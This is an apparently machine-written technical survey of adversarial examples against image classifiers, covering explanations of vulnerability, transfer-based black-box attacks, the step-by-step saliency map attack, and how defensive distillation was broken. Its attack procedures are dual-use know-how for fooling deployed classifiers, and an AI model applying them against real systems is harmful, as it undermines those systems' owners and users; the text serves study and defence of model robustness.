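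Weights also tend to be smaller when there are more of them. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that people normally start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. A typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the shift is roughly

$$\varepsilon \cdot n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \varepsilon \sqrt{n}$$

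In the CIFAR-10 example above, the score shifted by 0.96. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values, so with weights of the same size the shift would be 47. If the weights were smaller by a factor of seven, the square root of 49, the shift would be 6.7.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the vulnerability of untrained networks of rectified linear units grows with $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions, almost regardless of how the layers connect. To test whether this also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 × 256 pixels by copying pixels and trained a convolutional network at each size. The gradients still grew with $\sqrt{n}$ and the networks became easier to fool, although their accuracy on unchanged images stayed the same. Training on attacked images weakened the effect and, when strong enough, removed it.

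The classifiers differ, which is why these results seem to contradict those of Tanay and Griffin. The support vector machine's weights follow the shapes of the digits, so evidence for the correct class adds up across pixels, as the effects of the attack do. With random weights, the contributions of a real image's pixels mostly cancel, but an attacker can still choose each pixel's change so that the effects add up. A trained network probably falls between these two cases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that on images outside the training set, gradients seemed to return to the pattern they had before training.

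Their experiments also support the linear explanation for very small changes. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained in many different ways, the average size of the input gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable a network was, even to attacks that took many steps. This test limited changes to 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 grey levels, so it doesn't show whether the same holds at 8/255.

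### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin also denied that a linear model with many inputs must have adversarial examples. They made images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine separated the classes perfectly and ignored the noise. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and then a person can't tell the image's class either.

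Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation called boundary tilting, in which adversarial examples exist where the boundary between two classes lies close to the data. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a classifier can put a large weight on a direction with little variation without losing accuracy. For example, suppose that $x_1$ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while $x_2$ stays within ±0.001. The score $x_1 + 100x_2$ classifies every real example correctly, because the second term is at most 0.1. But changing $x_2$ by 0.012 reverses the answer, whereas an attacker changing only $x_1$ would need to move it by about 1.

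Tanay and Griffin made a classifier of 3s and 7s easier to fool by weakening regularisation, the penalty on large weights. With strong regularisation, the classifier's weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. Tanay and Griffin think the pattern that Goodfellow and colleagues found unrecognisable also represents this difference. With weak regularisation, the weights looked like noise, much smaller perturbations fooled the classifier, and its error rate on new digits rose.

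The researchers suggested that deep networks suffer from a similar kind of overfitting, because the noise-like perturbations resembled the one on the panda. They didn't test this on a deep network, and one of their results complicates the explanation. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the error rate fell to 1.2%, but the boundary was tilted more than in any of the earlier classifiers, which made the classifier easier to fool.

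### Predictive but fragile features

In 2019 a team at MIT proposed that the noise-like patterns contain real information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the limit:

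$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps it classify images. If some of those features are fragile, the network will still learn them, and an attacker can reverse them without changing anything a person notices.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image and added a small perturbation that made a standard network choose that class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", and nearly the whole training set would seem mislabelled to a person. In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary,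 correctly labelled ones, using CIFAR-10 and an easier version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The network trained with the fixed rule scored lower than the other, at 43.7%, but its result is stronger evidence. Under that rule, a network that learned to recognise visible dogs would call them cats and get every dog in the test set wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have used something in the perturbations that also occurs in real images of the new class.

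This would also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on relabelled images made with one standard network. Adversarial examples from that network most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images.

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling result, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

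Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only features that provably withstand small changes. With random wrong labels in training, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features may account for a good part of that experiment's result. With labels changed by the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so this leakage does not undermine the fixed-rule experiment, the more important of the two.

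Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples are unrelated to useful features. He used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each one. Ordinary PGD examples made for one CIFAR-10 network succeeded against it 99.6% of the time and led a newly trained network to the same wrong class 52.1% of the time. He then changed the attack so that each step also kept the predictions of ten other networks correct. The new examples still fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but transferred only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, accuracy on the real test set was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD examples.

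He also built a data set with no fragile features, in which each image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white and 10% of the labels were wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes with a very large margin. But when a deep network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a tiny perturbation changed its answer on almost every image, so overfitting alone can also cause adversarial examples.

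Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They saw Nakkiran's first result as further support for their account of transfer, because the examples that didn't transfer also taught a new network nothing useful. Their reply seems right. The relabelling experiment shows that standard attacks change predictive patterns, and Nakkiran's shows that an attacker can avoid those patterns and still fool one network. Neither result conflicts with the linear explanation, which describes how small changes add up but not why a network gives weight to patterns that look meaningless to people.

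### Superposition

Since 2025, several papers have looked for an answer in the way networks store information. Here a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with $d$ outputs has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means that it stores more features than this by letting the directions overlap. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, a later layer that looks for feature $j$ receives

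$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $h$ is the layer's output. The sum on the right is interference. It normally stays small because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, changing each of them by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the reading by 0.5. This is the linear argument again, now inside the network, and it suggests why the changes look meaningless: they involve features that have nothing to do with the target except a shared direction.

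*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became more vulnerable. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, so superposition and vulnerability each affected the other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds that such training makes networks drop more features, and that the dropped features interfere more on average than those they keep.

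The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, an ImageNet network, so they estimated it from how well a second network, a sparse autoencoder, reconstructed ResNet18's internal signals. The autoencoder did better on versions trained to resist attack, which is the result they expected if those versions have less superposition.

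Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best perturbation for a small linear network with a narrow middle layer. PGD found nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. This match is limited evidence that overlapping features cause the vulnerability, because gradient steps in a linear network should find roughly the best direction whether or not features overlap. Their transfer result is more informative. The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their features more alike. Attacks on larger image classifiers with an added narrow layer also followed the predicted pattern. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't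 the only cause.

### Transfer as a tool

An attacker can use transfer without knowing which of these explanations is correct. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors through a surrogate. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed this into a general black-box attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* in 2016. Their attacker has no access to the target's weights or training data and sees only the class the target assigns to each image.

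The attacker uses the target to label a small set of suitable images, then trains a substitute network on those labels. The set is too small to show where the target's decision boundaries lie, so the attacker makes more images by moving existing ones a step in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for the label the target gave them. The attacker gets the target's labels for these too, retrains the substitute on the larger set, and repeats the process a few times. The added queries therefore cover regions where the substitute's output changes quickly, which is where it most needs correction.

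Papernot and colleagues used a substitute model to attack a digit classifier that MetaMind ran online, and the classifier mislabeled 84% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute. The substitute doesn't need the same design as the target, or even the same accuracy, as long as its gradients point in a similar enough direction. Hiding a model's weights therefore gives little protection if anyone can send it images and see its predictions.

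## 2015: the saliency map attack, which changes few pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), first posted in November 2015, describes the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a white-box attack that Papernot and several of the same colleagues developed before their black-box attack. Whereas FGSM shifts every pixel slightly, JSMA changes a small number of pixels, each as far as it will go, until the network assigns the image to a particular wrong class. One reason for changing so few was that other kinds of input are harder to alter than images. For example, an attacker can change only a few features of a malicious program without breaking it.

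### The Jacobian

FGSM needs one derivative per pixel, that of the loss. JSMA needs the derivative of every class output $F_j$ with respect to every pixel $x_i$. The table of these derivatives is the Jacobian:

$$J_{ji} = \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For MNIST, the Jacobian has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries. Papernot and colleagues also call it the forward derivative, because they compute it from the input layer towards the output instead of backwards from the loss. The loss gradient in FGSM is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows for the ten logits, so it shows whether a pixel helps the attack overall but not which classes the pixel affects. With the full Jacobian, an attacker can look for pixels that favour one chosen class. The Jacobian also takes more computation, because its size grows with the number of classes as well as the number of pixels. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues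 (2022) point out in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that research on attacks has largely overlooked this extra computation.

Papernot and colleagues illustrated the use of the derivatives with a very small network, which had two inputs, two hidden units and one output and was trained to compute the logical AND. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 only if both inputs round to 1. With inputs of 1 and 0.37, the network outputs 0.11, which correctly rounds to 0. Raising the second input to 0.43 raises the output to 0.95, although the correct answer is still 0. The output rises 14 times as much as the input. When the second input is close to 0, the derivative is small and an equal change has very little effect. An attacker who knows the derivatives can therefore skip inputs where a change would have little effect.

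### Scoring the pixels

To move an image into a target class $t$, the attacker wants pixels that raise the output for $t$ and lower the outputs for the other classes. JSMA gives each pixel a score for this:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \, \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

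The scores for all pixels form the saliency map, named after an earlier tool for showing which parts of an image a network relies on. A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the target's output or raise the total of the other outputs. Otherwise, its score is the product of the sizes of the two effects. To darken pixels instead, an attacker reverses both conditions.

The outputs $F_j$ could be either the logits or the probabilities, and Papernot and colleagues got better results with the logits. Softmax, they explain, produces extreme derivatives that make the map less accurate. The formula for the derivative of a probability shows why:

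$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t \left( \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

Their network typically gave the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and some wrong digits less than 0.000001. For such a class, the factor $p_t$ shrinks every derivative to less than a millionth of the expression in brackets. The derivatives grow enormously as the image approaches the target class.

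With probabilities, the two conditions are equivalent, because probabilities always add up to 1 and whatever raises the target's probability lowers the others by the same total amount. The score is then the square of the target's derivative. Logits have no fixed sum, so a pixel can raise the target's logit and the others' at once, and the second condition rules out pixels that the first would allow.

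### Why JSMA changes pixels in pairs

With logits, very few single pixels meet both conditions. JSMA therefore adds up the derivatives of two pixels and applies the conditions to the sums, so that one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. Papernot and colleagues give this example:

| | Target derivative | Sum for the other classes | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | no, the other classes rise slightly |
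| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | no, the target falls slightly |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | yes, with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

Larger groups would give the attacker even more freedom, but the number of combinations rises steeply with the size of the group.

The complete attack on an MNIST digit runs as follows:

1. Choose a target class and put all 784 pixels in the search set.
2. Compute the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel of the current image.
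3. For each pair of pixels in the search set, add up the two target derivatives to get $\alpha$, and all the derivatives for the other classes to get $\beta$.
4. Among the pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, pick the one with the largest score, $-\alpha\beta$.
5. Change both pixels by $\theta$. With $\theta = +1$, both become completely white.
6. Remove any changed pixel that is now fully black or white from the search set.
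7. Stop if the network chooses the target class, if the attack has used up its allowance of pixels, or if the search set is empty. Otherwise return to step 2.

Papernot and colleagues chose $\theta = +1$ because smaller steps meant changing more pixels. They capped the distortion, the share of pixels changed, at 14.5%. At two pixels per round, the cap allows 56 rounds, which change 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image. Higher caps hardly increased the success rate.

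### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Their version classified 99.41% of MNIST's test images correctly. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and each took less than a second. The success rate was 97.05% on both training and test images, so the network was just as vulnerable on images it had been trained on.

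Darkening pixels ($\theta = -1$) worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts and changing 3.62% of pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing bright pixels removes information that the network needs to recognise any digit. Another likely reason is that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves few pixels to darken.

Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy starting points for the attack, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, but 1 and 7 were very hard. This roughly fits an attack that can only add white, since extra strokes can turn a 1 into something else, but turning an 8 into a 1 would mean erasing most of it. Papernot and colleagues tracked the probabilities during the attack and found that the difficult part was leaving the original class. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of changes for hard and easy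 pairs.

They also looked for a way to predict this difficulty without running the attack. Their measure, the adversarial distance, is 1 minus the share of pixels, or of pixel pairs, with a nonzero score in the first round, so it is close to 1 when few of them can help the attack. Averaged over 1,000 images, its pattern across class pairs was similar to the one they had measured with real attacks. A defender could therefore estimate from a single saliency map which images are most at risk, at least for this attack on this network.

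In another test they started from a completely black image. The specks that JSMA added formed recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. They took this as a sign that the map finds pixels relevant to each class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* with attacks that made smaller changes, none of the digits were recognisable. This showed that the network didn't need a digit's shape to choose the class, and that JSMA had changed the image more than necessary.

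### Can people still read the digits?

Papernot and colleagues showed original and altered digits to 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. People correctly named 95.3% of the unchanged digits, about 90% of the images with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of the more heavily altered images. The average successful attack changed 4% of the pixels, well below the 14.29% threshold.

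People read the altered digits about as well as the originals when the attack changed each chosen pixel by at most 0.7 in either direction. But when it changed each one by 1 ($\theta = +1$ or $-1$), they were right about 90% of the time.

The study shows that people can still read most of the altered digits correctly, which is enough to count the images as adversarial examples. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that people can't perceive the perturbation, because participants had to name the digit, not say whether someone had altered it, and bright specks on a black background are easy to see. Papernot and colleagues also noticed that the squared differences between neighbouring pixels always added up to more in the altered images than in the originals, so a simple program could have separated the two in this experiment.

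### Wasted changes and the number of pairs

JSMA picks the best pair of pixels in each round and never undoes a change. Once a pixel turns white, it leaves the search set for good, even if later changes make it unnecessary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives a rough idea of how many unnecessary pixels this changes. For randomly chosen targets on a different MNIST network, with no cap on the number of pixels, JSMA changed 56 pixels on average when it used logits and 45 when it used probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack, which is slower, needed only 16.

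The pair search is a more serious obstacle. MNIST's 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and about 11 billion pairs, and the attack has to search them again in every round. For the 299 × 299 images that Inception v3 takes, there are about 36 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on this network. A search over single pixels succeeded far less often, so they recorded the attack as failing on every ImageNet picture. Because this result reflects the amount of computation the search needs, it does not show whether ImageNet networks resist changes to a few pixels.

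JSMA is fast on small images. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) report in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* that an ordinary laptop made nine adversarial examples from MNIST in two seconds. They see this speed as one reason JSMA is widely used outside image classification, for instance to test systems that detect network intruders.

### Variants of the saliency map

The original attack requires the attacker to choose a target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, removed both requirements in turn. Their non-targeted version lowers the output for the correct class and stops when the classifier predicts any wrong class. It took only one or two more rounds than a targeted attack on the easiest wrong class. An attacker doesn't know beforehand which class is easiest and would have to run the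 targeted attack on all nine wrong classes to find out, so a single non-targeted run saves most of that computation.

Their second version, Maximal JSMA, considers every class and both directions in each round and makes the change with the highest score. It also records earlier changes so that it doesn't alternately brighten and darken the same pixel. This version fooled an MNIST network on every digit the network had classified correctly, changing 14.9 pixels on average. When they used steps of 0.1 and let no pixel change by more than 0.5, the attack changed an average of 31.5 pixels, but the perturbation's average ℓ2 length fell from 3.04 to 1.71, which makes the specks fainter. The success rate fell slightly, to 98.2%.

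Combey and colleagues found a weakness in JSMA's score, which gives equal weight to every class except the target. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 and all the others zero, and the attacker's target is the second class. The attacker only needs to raise the target's probability above the first class's. Suppose also that brightening a pixel would lower the first class's logit by 2 and raise the logits of two classes with zero probability by 1.5 each. The changes for the non-target classes sum to +1, so JSMA rejects the pixel even though brightening it would help.

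Weighted JSMA multiplies each of the other classes' derivatives by that class's probability. The sum in the example becomes 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the pixel passes. The weights come from the derivative of the target's log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - p_t)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j \neq t} p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

If the target's logit rises and the weighted sum falls, this derivative must be positive, so a small enough change to the pixel will make the target more probable. The original conditions don't guarantee this increase.

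A further version, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies each derivative by the distance between the pixel's current value and its maximum, so a pixel that is already almost white scores low even if its derivative is large. How far each pixel could move also determined the answer in the earlier four-pixel example under an ℓ0 limit. Both versions reached their targets faster than JSMA and with fewer changes. They generally changed more pixels than Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack but ran more than 50 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

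Sheatsley and colleagues, who include JSMA's co-author Patrick McDaniel, treat the saliency map as one interchangeable part of an attack. They rewrote it so that it needs neither a target nor a direction, then combined it with the loss functions, norms and optimisers of other well-known attacks to produce 576 attacks, 568 of them new. No attack was best in every setting, and the ranking depended on the data, the limit on changes to the image, the computing budget, and whether the network had been trained on attacked images.

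### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues also tried to protect their network by adding 18,000 JSMA examples to its training set. This lowered the attack's success rate by 7.2% and raised the average number of changed pixels by 37.5%. At about the same time, the group proposed a defence that needs no adversarial examples.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. It uses a softmax with an extra constant $T$, the temperature:

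$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax. At a temperature of 20, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities it gives to each class.
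3. Train a second network of the same design at this temperature, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

An ordinary label identifies an image only as a 7, whereas the recorded probabilities might be 60% for a 7 and 40% for a 1, so the second network also learns that this 7 looks rather like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected training on these probabilities to prevent overconfidence and make the network's output change more smoothly from one image to the next. They also showed that, for given logits, a higher temperature makes the derivatives of the probabilities smaller. Their intuition was that training would store this lower sensitivity in the weights and that it would remain after the temperature returned to 1, but they noted that this needed further analysis.

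They tested the defence with JSMA on 100 images from each data set. For each image, the attack targeted all nine wrong classes in turn and could change at most 112 input values.

| Training | JSMA success on MNIST | JSMA success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
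| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on unchanged images by less than 1.4 percentage points, but it shrank the derivatives almost to zero. Their average size was below $10^{-40}$ for only 8 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at a temperature of 100. Papernot and colleagues took the tiny derivatives as proof of a smoother network. They argued that the defence "does not start an arms race", because existing attacks were already close to optimal for any network and it wasn't clear how an attacker could adapt.

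### How Carlini and Wagner defeated it

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner showed that a few small changes to JSMA were enough to defeat the defence. The defence was weak because it returned the temperature to 1 after training. During training at $T = 100$, softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times as large. In Carlini and Wagner's copy of the defence, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. At a temperature of 1, softmax no longer divides these large logits by 100.

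For example, multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 100 lowers the second class's probability from 0.24 to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The derivative of that probability nearly vanishes too, because it contains the probability as a factor. The third class's probability becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The order of the classes and the boundaries between them don't change, so the adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the derivatives of the probabilities has no usable signal for finding them.

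The original JSMA used logits, which don't have this problem. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner privately that they had switched to the probabilities when they tested distillation.

Carlini and Wagner kept the probabilities but divided the logits by $T$ first, which made the derivatives usable again. They also replaced the product in the score with the difference $\alpha - \beta$, and found that searching single pixels then worked no worse than searching pairs. This makes sense because, with probabilities, the difference is twice the target's derivative, so a pixel can meet the conditions without being paired with another. The attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST digits at $T = 100$, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison isn't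 entirely fair, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network safer.

Days later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM. Carlini and Wagner agreed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published in August. FGSM at first failed for the same reason as the other attacks, but it still failed after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

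Their new attacks, however, succeeded on every distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried, under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. For random targets on MNIST, the few-pixel attack changed an average of 19 pixels on the distilled network and 16 on an ordinary one. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the size of the perturbation that the new ℓ2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

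Another attack needed no gradients from the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and required the target class's logit to exceed all others by a margin. With a margin of 20, nearly all the examples transferred to another ordinary network. Fooling a distilled network required a margin of 40, but at that margin every example worked. Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder, but an attacker could overcome this by raising the margin.

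Carlini and Wagner reported that the logit version of JSMA also fails on distilled networks. They blamed the larger logits, which they thought made the attack give too much weight to classes that hardly matter. But size alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the score of every pair by 10,000, and JSMA still picks the same pixels. Wiyatno and Xu later found that the logit version succeeded on all distilled MNIST digits when it brightened pixels and on 98.7% when it darkened them. The brightening attack needed fewer pixels at $T = 100$ than at $T = 1$ (37.1 instead of 52). Wiyatno and Xu set no cap on the number of pixels and counted only the easiest target for each image, which may account for part of the disagreement.

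Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could evade the defence in two ways. They could transfer adversarial examples from an undefended surrogate, or use attacks that get around gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless without removing the errors. The revised defence keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an eleventh class for suspicious inputs. The first network classifies each training image 20 times with some of its units randomly switched off. The more its logits vary, the more of the label's probability goes to the extra class. The second network trains on these labels, so it learns to give the extra class more probability for images on which the first network was uncertain.

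The new network classified 97.28% of unchanged MNIST digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one. It recognised or flagged many FGSM and JSMA examples with an ℓ2 length below 4, but larger perturbations and some examples from an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's evaded it. Examples made on a surrogate worked about as well as those made on the defended network itself. They should have worked much better if masked gradients had been the main protection. Papernot and McDaniel called this evaluation preliminary and had tested the new defence only on MNIST.

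## 2016 to 2026: repeated gradient steps, and training on attacked images

FGSM is fast enough for adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images with their correct labels. This defence has lasted much longer than defensive distillation. But the first versions used FGSM examples, and by 2017 researchers had shown that this gives little protection against multi-step attacks.

### Training on FGSM examples

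In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with a mixture of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\tilde J(\theta, x, y) = \alpha\, J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, their first guess, and tried no other value because it worked well enough. The attack always uses the network's current weights, so the adversarial examples change as the network trains.

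For logistic regression, the second half of this loss is the worst-case loss given earlier, $\log(1 + e^{\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - ys})$. Lowering it favours a small $\lVert w \rVert_1$, as does L1 weight decay, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. But here the term is inside the loss, so it stops mattering once the margin $ys$ is large, whereas weight decay penalises the weights whatever the margin. On maxout networks, FGSM training worked well with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error even on its training images.

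Adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error rate on unchanged MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The team then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training. The larger network's error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training, matching the best earlier result for networks that don't use the arrangement of the pixels. Without adversarial training, it overfitted slightly and misclassified 1.14% of the digits.

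The effect on attacked digits was much larger:

| Training | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images only | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise, +0.25 or −0.25 on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise, any value between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Noise barely helped, because random changes nearly cancel out. The paper gives the 17.9% after the switch to the larger network, so network size may account for part of the improvement.

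Examples made on an ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made with its own gradients. This was odd, because an attacker who has the network's gradients should do better than one who doesn't. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues later cited the result in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) as an early hint that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to black-box attacks.

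### Many small steps

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues extended FGSM by repeating it with a small step size $\alpha$. Starting from $x_0 = x$, their basic iterative method computes

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_i + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_i, y))\big\}$$

The clipping keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one grey level per step and took slightly more steps than needed to reach the limit, for example 20 steps when $\varepsilon$ was 16 levels.

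A two-pixel image shows what the extra gradients are for. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two pixels in grey levels, with a limit of 4, and let the loss be

$$J(a, b) = 2 + 0.1a + 0.05b - 0.05ab$$

At the original image, both derivatives are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by 4. But the last term makes the two changes work against each other, and the loss falls from 2 to 1.8. The attack has made the network more confident in the correct answer. The iterative method, with steps of one level, finds out in time that the second derivative has changed sign:

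| Step | Change (a, b) | Derivatives at that point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0.10, 0.05) | 2.00 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.05, 0) | 2.10 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (0.05, −0.05) | 2.15 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (0.10, −0.10) | 2.30 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (0.15, −0.15) | 2.55 |
| 7 | (4, −4) | (0.30, −0.15) | 3.00 |

After the fourth step, clipping holds the first pixel at 4 while the second continues to fall. The final loss of 3 is the highest possible within the limit. But when the same procedure starts from (−2, 3), it ends at (−4, 4) with a loss of 2.6 and can't improve further. Attackers therefore often run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

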